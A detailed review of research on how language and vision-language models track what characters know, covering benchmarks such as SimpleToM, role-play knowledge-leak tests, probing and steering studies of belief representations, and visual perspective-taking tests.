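### SimpleToM

Gu and colleagues tested both abilities with stories of two sentences. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket checkout. The model answers three questions:

- **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
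- **Judgement:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The behaviour question tests whether a model tracks what Mary knows, because she would report the mould if she knew about it. The story never says that Mary can't see into the can. Gu and colleagues avoided words such as "sees" and "notices", so the reader has to use everyday experience to infer what she knows.

The researchers wrote one example story for each of ten situations in which people lack information, such as buying second-hand goods with hidden flaws or being elsewhere when someone cheats in an exam. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus suggested new people and objects and wrote three stories about each set, with hidden facts of differing seriousness. The models also wrote two possible next actions for each story, one for a person who doesn't know the hidden fact and one for a person who somehow does. A second round with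 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought the total to 3,600 stories.

Three crowdworkers then checked each story. They had passed a qualifying test that only 19 of 100 candidates passed. They answered four questions:

- Is the hidden fact different from what people would normally expect?
- Is the character unlikely to notice it?
- Is the first action likely only if the character doesn't know the fact?
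- Is the second action likely only if the character does know it?

A single "no" from any worker ruled a story out, which left 1,147.

The version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 covers 21 models, of which GPT-5 is the newest. Some of the scores, in percentages:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
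| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1, high effort | 98.7 | 60.2 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character was unaware, but it can't have answered all three questions correctly for more than 40% of the stories. Guessing would give 50% on each question, and several models scored far below that on judgement. They usually called purchases like Mary's unreasonable, as if she had known about the mould. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the judgement question on three models, but these didn't help. People who answered questions about 50 of the stories were much more consistent. *DialToM* (2026) notes that models showed a similar gap between tracking mental states and predicting behaviour on another benchmark, RecToM.

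The awareness scores may overstate the models' ability to track what characters know. The awareness questions ask only about characters who don't know the hidden fact, so a model that always answers "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B scored 92%, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored only 62%, which suggests that the smaller model favoured one answer. Gu and colleagues didn't ask about informed characters because a model can predict their behaviour from the facts alone. That is true, but such questions would have shown whether a model was answering "no" by default. A bias towards "no" is unlikely to fully explain the stronger models' scores, since they also do well on BigToM, where some characters do see the change.

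Yang and colleagues give a single score of 77% for GPT-5.4 on SimpleToM. GPT-5 averaged 68% over the three questions, so the newer model seems to have improved, but a model that averages 77% could still score much lower on judgement than on awareness.

### How much a reminder helps

If a model can work out that Mary is unaware but doesn't use that fact, a reminder should help. Gu and colleagues tried several kinds of help. The scores are percentages.

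| Help given | GPT-4o, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 15.3 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| An instruction to think step by step | 62.8 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 39.4 |
| The model's own answer to the awareness question | 82.8 | 42.2 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
| An instruction to think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 77.8 |
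| The awareness answer and the more specific instruction | 93.5 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |

Reasoning helped much more when the instruction mentioned awareness. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o, told only to think step by step, reasoned that the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control. It never considered whether the neighbour knew about the snake. When the instruction mentioned awareness, GPT-4o concluded that the neighbour would offer to help carry the toolbox.

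The high scores in the last row also show that the stories are answerable. But the prompts in that row direct the model to the relevant part of the problem, so the scores don't show what it would do in an ordinary conversation.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) repeated the test on three smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99% on awareness, 29% on behaviour and 26% on judgement. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63%. Adding a brief round of training on an answered question from a related story raised it only 7 points more, to 70%.

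When Saxena and colleagues put an answered question in the prompt instead of training on it, Llama's behaviour score rose to 66%, but its judgement score fell to 14%. They conclude that ordinary testing understates what the models can do. They don't claim that the models already had all the necessary knowledge, because an answered question can supply some of it.

Their baseline scores also differ from those of Gu and colleagues, who got 88%, 39% and 55% from Llama 3.1 8B. The two teams probably asked the questions or extracted the answers differently. The drop from awareness to behaviour appears in both sets of results, but its size depends on the set-up.

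### Facts the character can't know

SimpleToM uses very short stories written by models. In January 2026, Yang and colleagues published two tests based on human-written stories. GPT-5 summarised each story and found or inserted a fact that one character couldn't know but would act on if they knew it. Human reviewers then corrected about 40% of the items and removed phrases that stated outright what a character didn't know.

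In the first test, the model predicts what a character will do next. Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, in a park. Out of Mark's sight, Rufus stops beside a badly injured person. Mark notices that the stick hasn't come back. The model must choose whether Mark looks for Rufus or calls an ambulance. A model that chooses the ambulance has treated Mark as if he knew about the injured person.

The second test measures whether a model can detect such a mistake in an existing story. Yang and colleagues rewrote 500 stories so that a character acts on something they couldn't know, and mixed them with 500 sound ones. The model classifies each story as logically consistent or inconsistent, but isn't told that the problem might concern knowledge. The scores are percentages.

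| | Next action | Sound stories accepted | Flawed stories detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 82 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69 | 88 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67 | 28 | 86 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 61 | 93 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 92 | 10 |

The two right-hand columns have to be read together because Gemini 3 Pro detected more flawed stories than people did but also wrongly flagged most of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 made the opposite error, accepting nearly every story. The human scores are approximate because they come from only two people, who answered 50 questions for each test.

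To find out why models missed the flaws, Yang and colleagues gave them progressively more help and scored how accurately they identified the faulty sentences. On flawed stories, GPT-5.4 scored 12 out of 100 without help. Highlighting the character's suspicious action raised this to 22, and also highlighting the fact the character couldn't know raised it to 30. The score reached 61 only when the instructions also said to consider what the character knew. People scored 86 with the two highlights alone.

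Searching a long story was therefore only part of the problem for GPT-5.4. Even when given both relevant passages, it sometimes failed to check whether the character knew the fact. Since this comparison used only flawed stories, some of the last gain could have come from the model becoming more likely to call any story flawed. But the same instruction also improved average accuracy by 13 points on the full set, which includes the sound stories, and by 15 points on the next-action test.

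### Characters who repeat what they couldn't hear

A role-playing model has to stay within a character's limits while writing freely. In games and simulations, a program often keeps a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, and passes it to a model that writes one character's lines. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether the lines are consistent with the record.

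In one scene, Alex says the glove is in the church, but the record states that a volunteer named Mira can't hear this. A companion then asks Mira what she learned about the item and its location. Qwen3.5-9B had her reply that she had heard Alex say the glove was in the church. When Zhang separately asked the same model whether Mira heard Alex, it answered no.

A character might also name the right place by luck. Each scene therefore has a counterfactual twin, which is identical except for the hidden fact. In the twin of Mira's scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. For each reply, let T be 1 if it names the object or place from its own version, and 0 otherwise. Let F be 1 if it names the object or place from the twin, and 0 otherwise. Then

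net use = 100 × the average of (T − F)

The table shows how three kinds of reply would score.

| Reply when Alex mentions the glove in the church | Reply when Alex mentions the broom in the stairwell | T − F for each reply | Net use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The glove is in the church." | "The broom is in the stairwell." | 1 and 1 | 100 |
| "Try the church." | "Try the church." | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| "I didn't hear anything." | "I didn't hear anything." | 0 and 0 | 0 |

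A guess that happens to be right in one version loses the model a point in the other, so guessing cancels out. If 70 of 100 replies named their own version's fact and 3 named the twin's, net use would be 67 percentage points.

In Zhang's main experiment, 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, played characters from a game series. The models had up to 40 billion parameters. Some scenes contained speech in a language the character didn't know (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish). Others contained English speech that the record marked as inaudible to the character. Net use was 67 points for the foreign speech and 72 for the inaudible speech. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden fact.

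Most models could state the limits correctly. Ten of the 11 were right about whether the character understood the foreign speech in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where they were right, net use was 68 points, so misunderstanding the record can't explain the leak. For inaudible speech, nine models were right in at least 87% of scenes. The other two, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano, were right in only 34% and 54%, so they must have misread the record in some cases. Some replies contained both the limit and the leak, as when one character claimed not to understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot.

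Models used the hidden information even when the companion didn't ask for it. For foreign speech, net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next.

In further scenes, net use was 61 points for actions the character couldn't see and 72 points for private messages to someone else. The leaks also affected where characters searched. When four models had to choose between two places, changing the hidden fact from one place to the other shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points. The models sent the character to a place the character had no reason to choose, as a three-year-old does in the Sally-Anne test.

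The instructions might partly explain this. In Mira's scene, the model is told to use the character sheet and the scene, which includes the hidden speech. But when Zhang changed the main experiment's prompts to add a rule that the character knows only what they could perceive and understand, net use fell by only about 20 points, from 82 and 87.

Zhang suggests that the models write like an all-seeing author. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and mention things a character failed to notice, so models have been trained on many scenes written from that perspective. When Zhang asked them to write the character's line as the scene's author, net use was only 6 points lower than in role-play. The small difference fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the experiment measured only what the models wrote.

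### Proprietary models and changes of layout

Zhang also tested six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger open-weight model. A model could avoid every leak by having characters claim they never hear anything, so the last column gives the share of replies that used the speech when the character could understand it.

| Model | Net use, foreign speech | Net use, inaudible speech | Use when allowed (%) |
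|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 99.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 93.8 |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked, although Zhang ran them at the lowest reasoning setting available. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose net use for foreign speech fell from 26 points to 3 at high reasoning effort. The task is therefore solvable, and the models that solve it don't just withhold everything.

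A model that succeeds in one format may fail in another. Gemma 4 31B leaked inaudible speech at 51 points in the main experiment but at only 4 points in simpler scenes like Mira's. To find the cause, Zhang swapped features of the main experiment into the simpler scenes' prompts one at a time. On the companion's question about what the speech contained, changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a new set of scenes. For Qwen3.8 27B, the character description had the largest effect, raising net use from 9 to 68 points.

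Changing the format also affected two proprietary models. When Zhang swapped the system prompt, character description, layout and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13. The other four stayed at or below 1 point. A near-zero score in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep a character's secrets in a different game.

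When Zhang gave the 11 open-weight models only what the character could observe, their average net use of hidden information fell from 61 points to zero, and their use of permitted information hardly changed. To create this "character view", a program keeps the events the character can perceive and replaces the others with what the character can still observe of them, such as Alex appearing to put something away. Deleting the hidden events completely also stopped models from using them, but characters then mentioned the observable part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the character view.

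As with filters for question answering, the program then does the tracking for the model and needs a correct record of who perceived what. Models were less reliable when they had to work out the character's view themselves. GLM-4.7-Flash was asked to list only what the character could perceive and understand, but 91% of its lists for foreign speech included the hidden facts.

### The curse of knowledge in people and models

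Zhang's title refers to a bias in people, who find it hard to set aside what they know when judging what someone else believes. The psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom demonstrated it in adults in 2007. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot repeated their task with language models in a workshop paper collected in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

Alice puts her violin in a blue container, one of four in a row, and goes outside. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers. The participant estimates how likely Alice is to look in each container first. There are three versions:

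- The participant learns only that the violin is in another container.
- The violin is in the red container, which now stands where the blue one was.
- The violin is in the purple container, which now stands somewhere else.

Alice knows the same things in all three versions, so her chance of looking in the blue container shouldn't depend on what the participant knows. But people who knew the violin's location rated Alice as 11 points more likely to look there. The increase was 15 points larger when the location was a plausible place to search. Overall, people gave the blue container a probability between 59% and 71%.

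GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% in every version and at all three reasoning settings tested, so it showed no sign of the bias. GPT-4o gave it only 43% when the violin's location was unspecified, but about 77% when the story named the location. Knowing the location therefore improved its answers, the opposite of the human bias. In the first version, it often answered where the violin might be instead of where Alice would look. In the other versions, it sometimes assumed that Alice would return to the same position in the row, whichever container was now there. GPT-4o-mini did worse, giving the blue container 12% to 35%.

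A lack of bias helps a model work out what Alice should believe, but not necessarily predict how people will answer. Yongsatianchot also asked the models how an average participant would answer. GPT-5 predicted 80% to 85% for the blue container, which was too high in every version. In some of its reasoning, it correctly mentioned that participants' own knowledge would affect their answers, but it underestimated how much.

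### Why the results can all hold

GPT-5 was almost perfect on Alice's violin but predicted behaviour correctly in only 64% of SimpleToM's stories. The violin task asks where Alice will look and follows the familiar Sally-Anne plot, in which an object is moved while a character is away. The story of Mary's trip to the supermarket has no such absence or move. Yang and colleagues add that a moved object gives a model two locations to choose between, whereas a single hidden fact, such as the injured person near Mark, has no outdated version to choose instead. A model that doesn't consider Mark's knowledge will use the fact.

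The instructions matter for the same reason. Mentioning awareness greatly improved scores on SimpleToM and also helped on both of Yang's tests. In Zhang's role-play, however, the open-weight models still leaked at more than 60 points when given a rule about the character's knowledge, so a missing hint doesn't fully explain their failures.

Answer format probably explains less. When Yang and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options from the next-action test and had GPT-5 grade free answers, scores didn't change much. Zhang found leaks both in free-form speech and in choices between two places.

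Extra reasoning helps only some models. It nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 5.5's leaks of foreign speech and cut Qwen3.8 27B's leaks of inaudible speech from 73 to 18 points, but most other open-weight models changed little. On Yang's next-action test, GPT-5 scored 57% at low effort and 58% at high effort. More reasoning helps little if none of it concerns what the character knows, as in GPT-4o's answer about the snake.

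Newer models are generally better, but o1-preview outperformed the later o1 and GPT-5 on SimpleToM's behaviour questions. The models with the strongest role-play results are newer than those Gu and Yang tested. Their task also differed, because what a character can hear is explicit in Zhang's scene records, whereas readers of the stories have to infer it. GPT-6 Sol's near-zero leak could therefore reflect a better model, an easier task or both. Running it on SimpleToM and Yang's stories would help separate these explanations.

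## Do models hold the observer's view separately from the true state inside the network?

In Zhang's role-play tests, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered that Mira couldn't hear Alex, yet had her repeat what Alex said. The output alone doesn't show whether the model lost track of what Mira could hear while writing her line, or kept track of it but didn't use it. Correct answers are also ambiguous, because they can come from shortcuts. Some researchers therefore study activations, the numbers a network computes for each word as the text passes through its layers.

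Researchers have two main tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a fact, such as whether Ana saw the milk move, from a weighted sum of activations. It can show that the activations contain that information. To test whether the model's answer depends on the information, researchers use an activation intervention, which means changing some activations while the model is running and checking whether the answer changes.

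### Two points of view in one network

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from BigToM, including one in which a coworker swaps Noor's oat milk for almond milk. They gave Mistral-7B a story followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains. They used one probe to predict whether the statement was true in the scene, and another to predict whether it was true as far as Noor knew.

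| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True in the scene? | True as far as Noor knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | oat milk | no | no |
| No | almond milk | yes | no |
| No | oat milk | no | yes |

The probes read the output of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Probes on many heads detected whether the statement was true in the scene. When they predicted whether it was true in Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

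That figure is higher than a linear rule could reach if a head recorded only two separate facts, whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement is true in the scene. The last column depends on whether those two facts match, so the rule would get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. The best heads therefore probably combine the two facts, although picking the best of many heads somewhat inflates their scores.

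Zhu and colleagues then steered the model by changing the output h of selected heads to

h + ασθ

where θ is a direction taken from a probe, σ is the usual spread of activations along it, and α sets the strength. The table gives the percentage of forward-belief questions answered correctly. "Both" again requires correct answers to both versions of a story.

| Steering | Mistral-7B: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek-7B: true belief | False belief | Both |
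|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "true for Noor" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "true in the scene" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "true for Noor, false in the scene" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Mistral's result is good evidence that these directions affect how the model uses Noor's perspective. Its score on "both" rose from 31% to 58%, well above the 25% that guessing would give. DeepSeek's result is weaker evidence, because it gained 27 points on false beliefs but lost 10 on true ones, and its score on "both" hardly changed. The last direction corresponds to the bottom row of the first table, so steering towards it may partly just make a model favour outdated beliefs.

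Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction to a different task, questions about what a character will do, and Mistral's score on "both" rose from 26% to 33%.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, added controls and tested 12 Pythia and Llama 2 models. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the original probes hadn't succeeded just by being flexible enough to fit any labels. Information about the true state appeared in the first layers, and information about the character's belief appeared in the middle ones. The belief information improved with model size and fine-tuning, but prompt changes that didn't affect the story's meaning could make it harder to read. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the omniscient view, which reflects the true state, was much more stable under such changes.

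A gain from steering also doesn't show what the model was using. Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on BigToM's forward-belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Using probes, they found more activity related to emotion and less related to questioning, and they conclude that emotional understanding caused the improvement. But Noor's story requires little emotional understanding, and steering may change many things that don't affect the answer.

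### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how language models get from the story to the answer. They couldn't change one detail in existing benchmarks without disturbing the rest, so they wrote a new set of stories, CausalToM. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. According to the prompt, characters know only about actions they perform or observe, and the answer is "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container.

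They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. According to their account, it answers "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" in four steps:

1. It marks Carla as the second character, the cup as the second object and coffee as the second drink. Prakash and colleagues call these marks ordering IDs.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the mark for the drink.
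3. At the end of the prompt, it matches the marks of the character and object in the question with the stored copies, and retrieves "second drink".
4. It uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

They call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks, because the model goes back to an earlier word for information only when it needs it.

To test the account, they ran the model on two stories and copied activations from one run into the other. In the second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea. The question is the same, but the correct answer is "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second. The table shows what happened when they copied the activations at the end of the prompt from the second run into the original run.

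| Layer of the copied activations | Answer |
|---|---|
| None copied | coffee |
| 34 to 52 | beer |
| After 56 | tea |

The account predicts "beer", even though that answer is wrong for both stories. In the middle layers, the second run holds only "first drink", which is beer in the original story. By the later layers, it has already retrieved the word "tea". Prakash and colleagues found consistent effects across 80 pairs of stories. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because the account predicted a specific and unlikely error.

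Other versions of the stories specify who can see whom, for example "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Bob should then know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story in which one character can see the other into a story in which that character can't. When the copying worked, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

| Where they copied activations | Layers at which the answer changed |
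|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer words | after 31 |
| Both | 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, changing both parts together had an effect, but changing either alone did not. This fits another lookback in which the question has to match a mark on the visibility sentence. It is less certain what the model retrieves from that sentence, though Prakash and colleagues think it is probably the ordering ID of the character being observed.

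CausalToM doesn't test false beliefs. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or has no idea. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, which does include false beliefs, and found similar steps at similar layers. However, the information was in different parts of the activations, so the model may use the same procedure but represent the information differently. They call the BigToM evidence preliminary.

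They also selected only models that did well overall, and only stories that the model answered correctly. Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same mechanism, but most of the smaller models they tried couldn't do the task reliably. None of the three main models consistently solved the stories about who can see whom when there were three characters.

Models may need other mechanisms for longer scenes. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested how models retrieve pairs such as "Ann loves pie" from lists. With 20 groups of items, order explained only about 20% of one Gemma model's behaviour in the middle of the list. Models also relied on the words themselves and on direct pointers to the answer. These tasks don't involve beliefs, but they suggest that order labels such as "first" and "second" won't be enough to track a long conversation.

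### Choosing between belief and reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* extends this account to direct conflicts between a belief and the truth. A typical text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers looked for the part of the activations that controls each answer, the believed color and the real one.

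At the colour words, they found no separate control for beliefs. They had selected a part of the activations for its effect on answers about Anna's belief, but it changed answers about reality almost as strongly. They did find a separation at the end of the question, where they inserted a small part of the activations from another text, which stated a belief about a different object in a different colour. In every case, this changed the model's answer from the true colour, red, to the colour Anna believed, blue, and never to the colour in the other text. The inserted activations must therefore have carried information about whose view to use, not which colour to name.

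Removing the part that selects beliefs reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The models therefore seem to store the colours in a common format and select between belief and reality when they reach the question, without needing a complete second copy of the scene for Anna.

The same experiments show that relying on a probe alone can lead researchers to look for the separation in the wrong place. A probe on the colour words could perfectly classify whether a colour came from Anna's belief or from reality, even though the part controlling the answer there didn't distinguish them.

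In this test, however, the text states Anna's belief outright. The researchers also used stories in which the model has to infer a belief from what someone saw, and found that inferred beliefs largely share the same storage as stated ones. They didn't test the choice between belief and reality on those stories, which are closer to the Sally-Anne test.

Two other works from 2026 suggest that some separation can be more permanent. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that found different attention heads for personal beliefs and for beliefs attributed to others in Pythia models. As each ability developed during training, disabling its heads had a larger effect. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied transformers (the type of network used in language models) that predict the behaviour of interacting agents. Each agent's belief had its own part of the activations, and the researchers could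 replace one belief at a time. Those networks don't read stories, so the result shows that the architecture can learn this separation, but not that a chatbot uses it when reading about Ana and Ben.

### GridToM

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, looked for the same distinction in models that process video. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos with matching text, split evenly between true-belief and false-belief scenes. In each video, two characters move around a grid with three rooms. Each scene has an omniscient version and a record of what the protagonist and the other participant could perceive, given that a closed door blocks everything behind it.

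In many attention heads, from the middle layers onwards, the probes could distinguish correct from incorrect combinations of viewpoint and belief. But a "false" example could have either the wrong viewpoint or the wrong conclusion about the belief, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting which version of the scene the model had received. Li and colleagues also had only 148 examples for the probes, with about 37 used for checking and the rest for training. *CARD* (2026), a later study of vision-language models, guards against choosing heads that score well only by chance by using separate sets of 222 scenarios to select and evaluate them.

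Steering the selected heads towards the protagonist's view changed the first-order scores as follows (in percentages, with video and text):

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 53.2 → 63.8 | 42.8 → 51.6 | 0.8 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.6 → 60.4 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 23.6 → 31.2 |

Li and colleagues describe these as substantial improvements, but LLaVA's 22% on "both" is still below the 25% expected from guessing. The new figures for Qwen2-VL can't all be right if they refer to the same pairs of scenes. A model that gets 60.4% of one version and 97.4% of the other right must get both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the reported figure is 31.2%.

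GPT-4o, tested without steering, got every false-belief question right but only 6% of the true-belief ones. Like o3-mini on ToMi, it answered as if the character had always missed the change.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model can have the right information and still not act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, in a small maze described in text. Before the model began to reason, probes detected with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Yet it sometimes walked into a wall after correctly answering, in a separate question, that the way was blocked. Editing activations that were easy for the probes to read had only a limited effect on the model's moves.

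This experiment concerns the model's own situation, but Mira's line could go wrong in the same way. A researcher could test this by training a probe to detect whether Mira heard Alex, applying it while the model writes her reply, and then strengthening that information to see whether the leak stops.

Probes also need to cover more than one role in a story. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* reports that when the text used a phrase such as "Marta thinks", Olmo2 13B tended to name an object's old location even for the character who had moved it. A probe trained only on characters who missed the move, for whom the old location is correct, might detect this habit and be mistaken for evidence that the model tracks what each character saw. Testing the probe on the character who moved the object would help distinguish the habit from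 such tracking.

These experiments require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't repeat them on GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the models studied date from 2023 or 2024 and answered without reasoning first. A reasoning model may write down who saw what before it answers, and it can then use that text. When Okcu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b part of its own reasoning from a different decision, its choice of move tended to follow the transplanted text. Such models may separate the observer's view from the true state partly in their written reasoning, where a probe on the original story wouldn't find it.

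## Does the same separation work with images and video?

In most of the stories so far, the model can read who left the room. In a photograph, it has to use where each person stands, which way they face and what is in between to work out what they can see. Psychologists call this visual perspective-taking and divide it into two levels. Level 1 is judging whether someone can see a thing. Level 2 is judging how the thing looks from where they are, such as knowing that a 6 on the table looks like a 9 to the person opposite. Children can make Level 1 judgments at an earlier age. Adults make them quickly by following a line of sight, but take longer over Level 2 the further they have to rotate the scene in their heads.

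Suppose Ana sits at a table, facing the camera. A partition on the table hides a blue cup from Ana and a green cup from the camera, while a red cup is visible to both. A card with a digit on it lies flat between Ana and the camera.

| Question | Whole scene | Camera's view | Ana's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: which cups are in view? | red, blue, green | red, blue | red, green |
| Level 2: what digit is on the card? | depends on where you stand | 6 | 9 |

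For the Level 1 question, the omniscient answer is all three cups and the observer answer is red and green. But the green cup is outside the camera's view, so a model that receives only the picture isn't omniscient. Test designers usually avoid this problem by placing everything relevant in view of the camera, so that the camera's answer matches the omniscient one. At Level 2, no single digit is the omniscient answer, because a full description would say how the card is turned and both digits would follow from it. The error to look for is therefore the camera's answer.

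### What is in the picture and what the figure sees

Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Through Their Eyes*, tested Level 1 with two sets of their own photographs. Isle-Bricks shows LEGO figures, objects and sometimes a wardrobe that may block the view. The perspective question is whether a particular figure can see an object, such as a cat, and the control question is whether that object is in the picture. Isle-Dots shows a man in a purple hoodie in front of walls with coloured shapes. The model has to say how many red dots he sees or, as a control, how many there are.

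They tested 12 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, in July and August 2024. The models averaged 83% on the control questions but 54% on the perspective questions, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Across models, scores on the two kinds of question were barely correlated (rank correlation 0.10).

In scenes with one object and a wardrobe, adding a second LEGO figure lowered the average score from 53% to 39%, and GPT-4o's from 71% to 37%. Góral and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble attributing a view to the right figure.

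The control questions show that a model has found the cat, but not that it can tell which way a figure is facing. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Recognition* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2025), tests this as well. It uses 144 photographs, each showing one figure and one object, and asks seven questions about each photograph. The scores below are percentages, with partial credit for answers such as "northeast" when only "north" is right.

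| Question | GPT-4o | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many figures are there? | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| In which compass direction is the object from the figure? | 99 | 96 | 90 | 88 |
| In which compass direction is the figure facing? | 73 | 65 | 56 | 47 |
| Does the figure see the object? (Level 1) | 88 | 59 | 56 | 54 |
| Where is the object from the figure's point of view? (Level 2) | 59 | 40 | 35 | 37 |

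Much of the difficulty already appears in the third row, which doesn't test what anyone sees. A model that misreads which way the figure faces will get the perspective questions wrong however well it reasons about them. Some models were also biased towards certain directions, and GPT-4 Turbo answered almost only "east" or "south". GPT-4o was better at saying whether the figure sees the object than at naming the direction it faces, so it could evidently sometimes tell that a figure was facing an object without working out the compass point.

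Claude 3 Sonnet got only 39% of the Level 1 questions right, partly for a different reason. In 39 of the 144 scenes, it responded that a toy figure can't see.

### FlipSet

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, tested Level 2 with a benchmark called FlipSet. Each of its 28 pictures shows a card with a few characters on it and a toy monkey on the far side. The model has to say what the monkey sees. If the card reads "81" to the camera, the options are:

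- "18", the correct answer
- "81", the camera's view
- "78", which resembles the correct answer
- "87", an unrelated number

With the options in 12 different orders, each model answers 336 questions.

The 103 models, which had between 1 and 90 billion parameters, averaged 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The best scored 34%. About 76% of all answers, or 83% of the wrong ones, gave the camera's view.

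The models usually recognised that the monkey had a different view, so failing to recognise it was not the main reason for their low scores on the full task. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving 24 of the models two control tasks with the same pictures. One asked them only to recognise that the monkey's view differs from the camera's, and the other asked for the rotated string without mentioning anyone's perspective. The models averaged 90.4% on recognition, 26.1% on rotation, and 10.3% on the full task. Across the 24 models, scores on the full task rose with rotation scores (a correlation of 0.75) but were unrelated to recognition scores (0.01).

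Wang and colleagues argue that the models also fail to combine the two abilities. Qwen2.5-VL-72B always recognised that the views differed and rotated 50.5% of the strings correctly, so it should have got about half of the full task right, but it got 34%. For 22 of the 24 models, the score on the full task was lower than the product of the two control scores. For most of them, this is weak evidence of a failure to combine abilities, because a model that scores 26% on rotation probably can't rotate the strings and is guessing. These models may instead have scored so low because, when they couldn't rotate the string, they copied the one in the picture, which was always among the options.

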